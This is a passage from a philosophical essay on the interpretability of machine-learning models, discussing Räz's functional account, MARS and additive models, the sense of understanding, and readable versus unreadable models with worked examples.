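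The regularity is more plausibly part of the reasoning, since it is why training produced these numbers and not others. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that in some ethically important areas, interpreting an output may even require a socio-structural explanation, which covers the society around the model. If recent movers miss payments because landlords in one district keep evicting tenants, studying the score will not reveal that. But a panel of lenders could have chosen the same points without any data, and their score would treat every applicant just as the trained one does. Someone who wants to know what the score does can therefore ignore where it came from. Rudin likewise uses "explanation" for an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

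A defender of the definition can therefore reject premise 2 by saying that a model has no reasoning beyond its computation. A narrower argument accepts that a model's reasoning is its computation, but replaces premise 2 with the claim that understanding a computation requires knowing how its output behaves in general, as well as being able to carry out the steps. The doctors who misdescribed their five-row apnea score could carry out the steps. So could a reader who followed all eight paths of the noughts-and-crosses tree without noticing the rule about corners, or one who mistook a redundant condition on a path for part of the reason. This argument is harder to answer because none of these failures involves the world outside the model.

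### What it takes to grasp a function

If following a model's steps is not enough to understand it, the definition needs a better account of what "understand" means. Philosophers of science have proposed tests of whether someone understands a theory, and these tests also work for models.

One test of understanding is whether people can use a representation to work out what would happen if something were different. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski base their account of understanding on such inferences in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) count a theory as intelligible to scientists who can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, Gambhir and colleagues note that people can tell from the form of Newton's law that closed orbits are possible, whatever the strength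 of gravity. A review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* stresses that this ability depends on scientists' skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

A reader can follow a model's rules without understanding its reasoning. For example, anyone can look up a higher bid in the 50 auction rules without seeing the general idea behind them.

### Räz's defence of readable models

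Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, draws on both tests in what is probably the best defence of readable models. Räz asks only for functional interpretability, meaning how well people grasp the fitted function as a whole. This is separate from whether the function is true of the world and how training produced it. The program's inner workings matter only if they help people grasp the function.

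This narrow aim is still worthwhile because people must know how a model behaves before they can ask why its behaviour fits the world or fails to. Applicants, officials and engineers also need to know what a model predicts, even if few of them care how it works inside. Räz accepts that a linear model's coefficients depend heavily on which features the analyst includes, but treats this as a problem for people who want to learn about the world from the model.

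Räz then examines why people find particular models easy to grasp. A linear model is easy to grasp mostly because of its formula. Each coefficient shows directly how the prediction changes with a feature, the features' contributions add up, and the same change in a feature has the same effect everywhere. Among smooth functions, only linear ones have this last property. Someone who learns how one flat's predicted price responds to an extra square metre has therefore learned it for all flats.

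The same inference fails for a decision tree. In the flat-price tree, adding 10 m² to a 60 m² flat near the centre changes nothing, while adding 10 m² to a 75 m² flat there raises its price from 300,000 to 480,000 euros. A reader has to see how the questions divide all possible flats into four regions and then look up the price in each. The diagram helps because it shows each region as a short series of answers, even when there are too many features to draw the regions.

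Räz looks for a mathematical property that would explain both cases and finds none. A small tree can be easy to grasp without being linear, smooth, continuous or even consistently rising or falling. The only functions that belong to both classes are constants, such as "every flat costs 300,000 euros".

### MARS and additive models

A method called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) combines the two forms, so it is a good test of whether one account could cover both. Its building blocks are hinges, written (x − t)₊, which equal x − t when that is positive and zero otherwise. The algorithm starts with a constant. At each step it adds the pair of terms that reduces the error most, where a term is either a hinge or the product of a hinge and a term already in the model. It then removes the least useful terms one by one. An invented result for flats, in thousands of euros, might be

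price = 200 + 4 × (area − 50)₊ − 10 × (distance − 3)₊ + (area − 80)₊ × (3 − distance)₊

A 100 m² flat 1 km from the centre costs 200 + 200 − 0 + 20 × 2 = 440. The last term is zero unless a flat is larger than 80 m² and less than 3 km from the centre, so it applies only in one region, much like a path in a tree. Within each region, the other terms behave like a linear model.

People grasp a MARS model in two stages. They first group the terms by the features they contain, which in this example gives one part for area, one for distance and one for both together. They then study each part separately, usually by plotting it. Räz finds the same two stages in additive models, which are restricted differently. Additive models rule out interactions but let each curve take almost any smooth shape, while MARS allows some interactions and builds everything from simple pieces.

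MARS treats the two kinds of simplicity separately. To decide how many terms to keep, the algorithm weighs accuracy against a complexity measure that is the sum of one part for the terms in the formula and another for the splits. No theory determines how much each part should count, so the analyst has to choose.

Räz concludes that interpretability varies along four dimensions: the number of features, the size of the model, and the complexity of its curves and of its interactions. A model can be simple on one dimension and complex on another. A small tree may involve interactions among four features, which nobody could draw as a heatmap, yet people can follow it because each interaction is a series of yes-or-no questions. An "if and only if" definition needs a threshold, and without a single scale there is no obvious place to put one. Räz does not think this makes the concept ill-defined.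 Mathematicians prove different theorems by very different methods, but they can still check whether a proof works. Likewise, people can state clearly what they grasp about a linear model or a tree, even though no single property makes both interpretable.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls interpretability meaningless, and it explains why the readable forms help at all. But it supports only a weaker version of the definition. Räz agrees that trees are interpretable only while they are small, so readable form makes understanding possible without guaranteeing it. Räz also relies on mathematics and textbook opinion rather than tests on readers.

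The idea that people grasp the function itself is also a problem for the account. The rule "at least five of these ten symptoms" is the same function whether someone writes it as ten equal coefficients or as a tree with 462 endpoints, but people could grasp it easily from the coefficients and hardly at all from the tree. They therefore find a function intelligible in a particular notation, and someone who calls a model unintelligible may only have seen it in one that is hard to read.

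### The feeling of understanding

People may also believe they understand a model when they don't. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people often accept an explanation because it feels satisfying, although that feeling doesn't indicate whether the explanation is true. Ptolemy, for example, was certain that the earth lay at the centre of the universe, because otherwise the pattern of lengthening and shortening days would make no sense.

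Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. Three to six months later, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as better than they had been. A study about causes of death found overconfidence. People who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time.

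Both biases are a particular danger with readable models. Someone who sees a risk curve jump at age 38 can easily think of a reason for it, like the data scientist who thought a planted error "makes sense". A black box gives people less material for such explanations. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) describes experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues in which ordinary people routinely overestimated how deeply they understood things, and suggests that scientists may do the same.

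De Regt replied to Trout in *Making Sense of Understanding*, defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters for knowledge. The tests of grasp fit this reply because they measure what people can do rather than how they feel. Räz also requires that people be able to teach others to grasp a model and to check one another's grasp of it. Trout's warning therefore applies mainly to calling models interpretable based on an impression, as Lou and colleagues did when they rated different forms of model with plus signs.

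Trout says that a strict programme of feedback can cure overconfidence, but that scientists rarely get such feedback. People who study a fitted model can get feedback on their understanding of the function, because they can guess what it will predict for an unusual case, run it and check within seconds. They have no comparable way to check their beliefs about why asthmatics survive pneumonia.

### Whether interpretability is the right goal

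Krishnan's more radical objection is that the whole dispute may be unnecessary. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Krishnan argues that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself, and so discourages people from looking for other solutions.

An auditor can test whether a lender's model discriminates against women without seeing its formula, by using repayment data to compare how often the model refuses women and men who would have repaid. Reading the formula might even mislead the auditor, since sex may be a suppressor, a variable that gets a coefficient because it removes noise from other inputs rather than because it predicts repayment itself.

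The philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that the explanations people want from automated decisions, for moral reasons, are difficult if not impossible to extract, and recommends judging the outcomes. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, think that fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. This kind of justification is the third meaning of "reasoning", and the loan score doesn't supply it. Bishop and Trout, in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, point out that simple statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts on a very wide range of problems. That is a reason to use the rules whether or not they give anyone insight.

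The pneumonia project shows the limits of judging a model by how well it predicts outcomes. If the researchers had tested the model on more patients from the same hospitals, its predictions of low risk for asthmatics would have looked accurate, because those patients had also received intensive care. The predictions would have become dangerous once the model was used to change who received that care. A tester who suspected the pattern could have found it in a black box by changing only the asthma input, but the researchers had not known to look for it and found it because they could read the rule.

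Reading a model is valuable for some purposes and replaceable for others. This fits Grote's view in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may prevent them from working in new settings or prevent clinicians from using them well. It is also compatible with most of what Krishnan says. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Räz disagrees with Krishnan mainly in holding that interpretability is worth pursuing for its own sake.

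### Simple equations with surprising behaviour

Even people who grasp a short formula may be unable to foresee its behaviour. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, give the example of the Lorenz system, three equations that describe how three quantities change over time:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

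Each line is easy to follow, but the values swing back and forth in a pattern that never repeats, and a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a completely different course. Palar and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate such a simulation could also be easy to read while its behaviour remains hard to understand.

The Lorenz system is not itself a supervised model, and most supervised models make a prediction in one step. The problem arises when people feed a model's predictions back into it. Suppose that an additive model with a single curve predicts an insect population from the previous year's, as a share of the most the habitat can hold:

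next year = 4 × this year × (1 − this year)

The population model's graph is a simple arch, and a reader can tell from it what the model will predict one year ahead. But if the population starts at 0.300, the model predicts 0.04 ten years later, and if it starts at 0.301, the model predicts 0.62. The definition counts the model as intelligible whether it is used to predict one year ahead or ten. A defender could reply that the model is only the one-year function, which people do understand. That is correct, but it is little help to an ecologist who needs a ten-year forecast.

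### Unreadable models with known properties

The claim that readable form is necessary faces the opposite kind of example, in which people know something important about a model they cannot read. One such property is monotonicity, for example that the predicted price never falls as floor area rises. The nine-number network from earlier lacks it because of its last line:

price = 200 + 4 × h₁ − 2 × h₂

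A larger area can never reduce the hidden units h₁ and h₂, so the price can fall only because of the −2. If training had ruled out negative numbers in that position, as well as negative weights on area in the hidden units, a larger area could never have lowered the price. The same proof holds for a network with a million hidden units and the same restrictions. Nobody could read that network, but a buyer could be certain that choosing a larger flat would never lower the estimate.

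Physicists build other guarantees of this kind into their models. Gambhir and colleagues list networks that respect the symmetries of relativity and galaxy classifiers designed around rotations and reflections of the image. They add that such networks are still harder to interpret than simple formulas.

Monotonicity alone doesn't make a model intelligible. A buyer who knows only that the predicted price rises with floor area cannot tell whether the prediction for a flat will be 200,000 euros or 2 million, because infinitely many functions have that property. Still, knowing that a model is monotonic gives people some grasp of the function, in Räz's graded sense. They can use this one property to draw counterfactual inferences and foresee the model's behaviour without calculating. People can therefore understand something about a model they cannot read, though they may still need a readable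 form to understand it well.

A better counterexample is a network that computes a simple function in a complicated way. Suppose the function is the linear formula price = 50 + 4 × area − 10 × distance. A network can calculate 4 × area with a thousand hidden units. Each unit multiplies the area by its own positive weight, and the last layer multiplies the result by a second weight. If the products of the thousand pairs of weights add up to 4, the total is exactly 4 × area. The network can treat distance in the same way. Nobody could see the formula by looking through thousands of weights, but someone with a proof that the network and the formula are equal would know everything about the function that a reader of the formula knows.

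Under the original definition, this network is unintelligible, because the definition refers to the rules, graphs or coefficients in which a model is written. Changing "is written" to "could be written" would fix this case, but a model's intelligibility would then depend on what people have managed to prove about it, and a network now considered a black box might turn out to have been intelligible.
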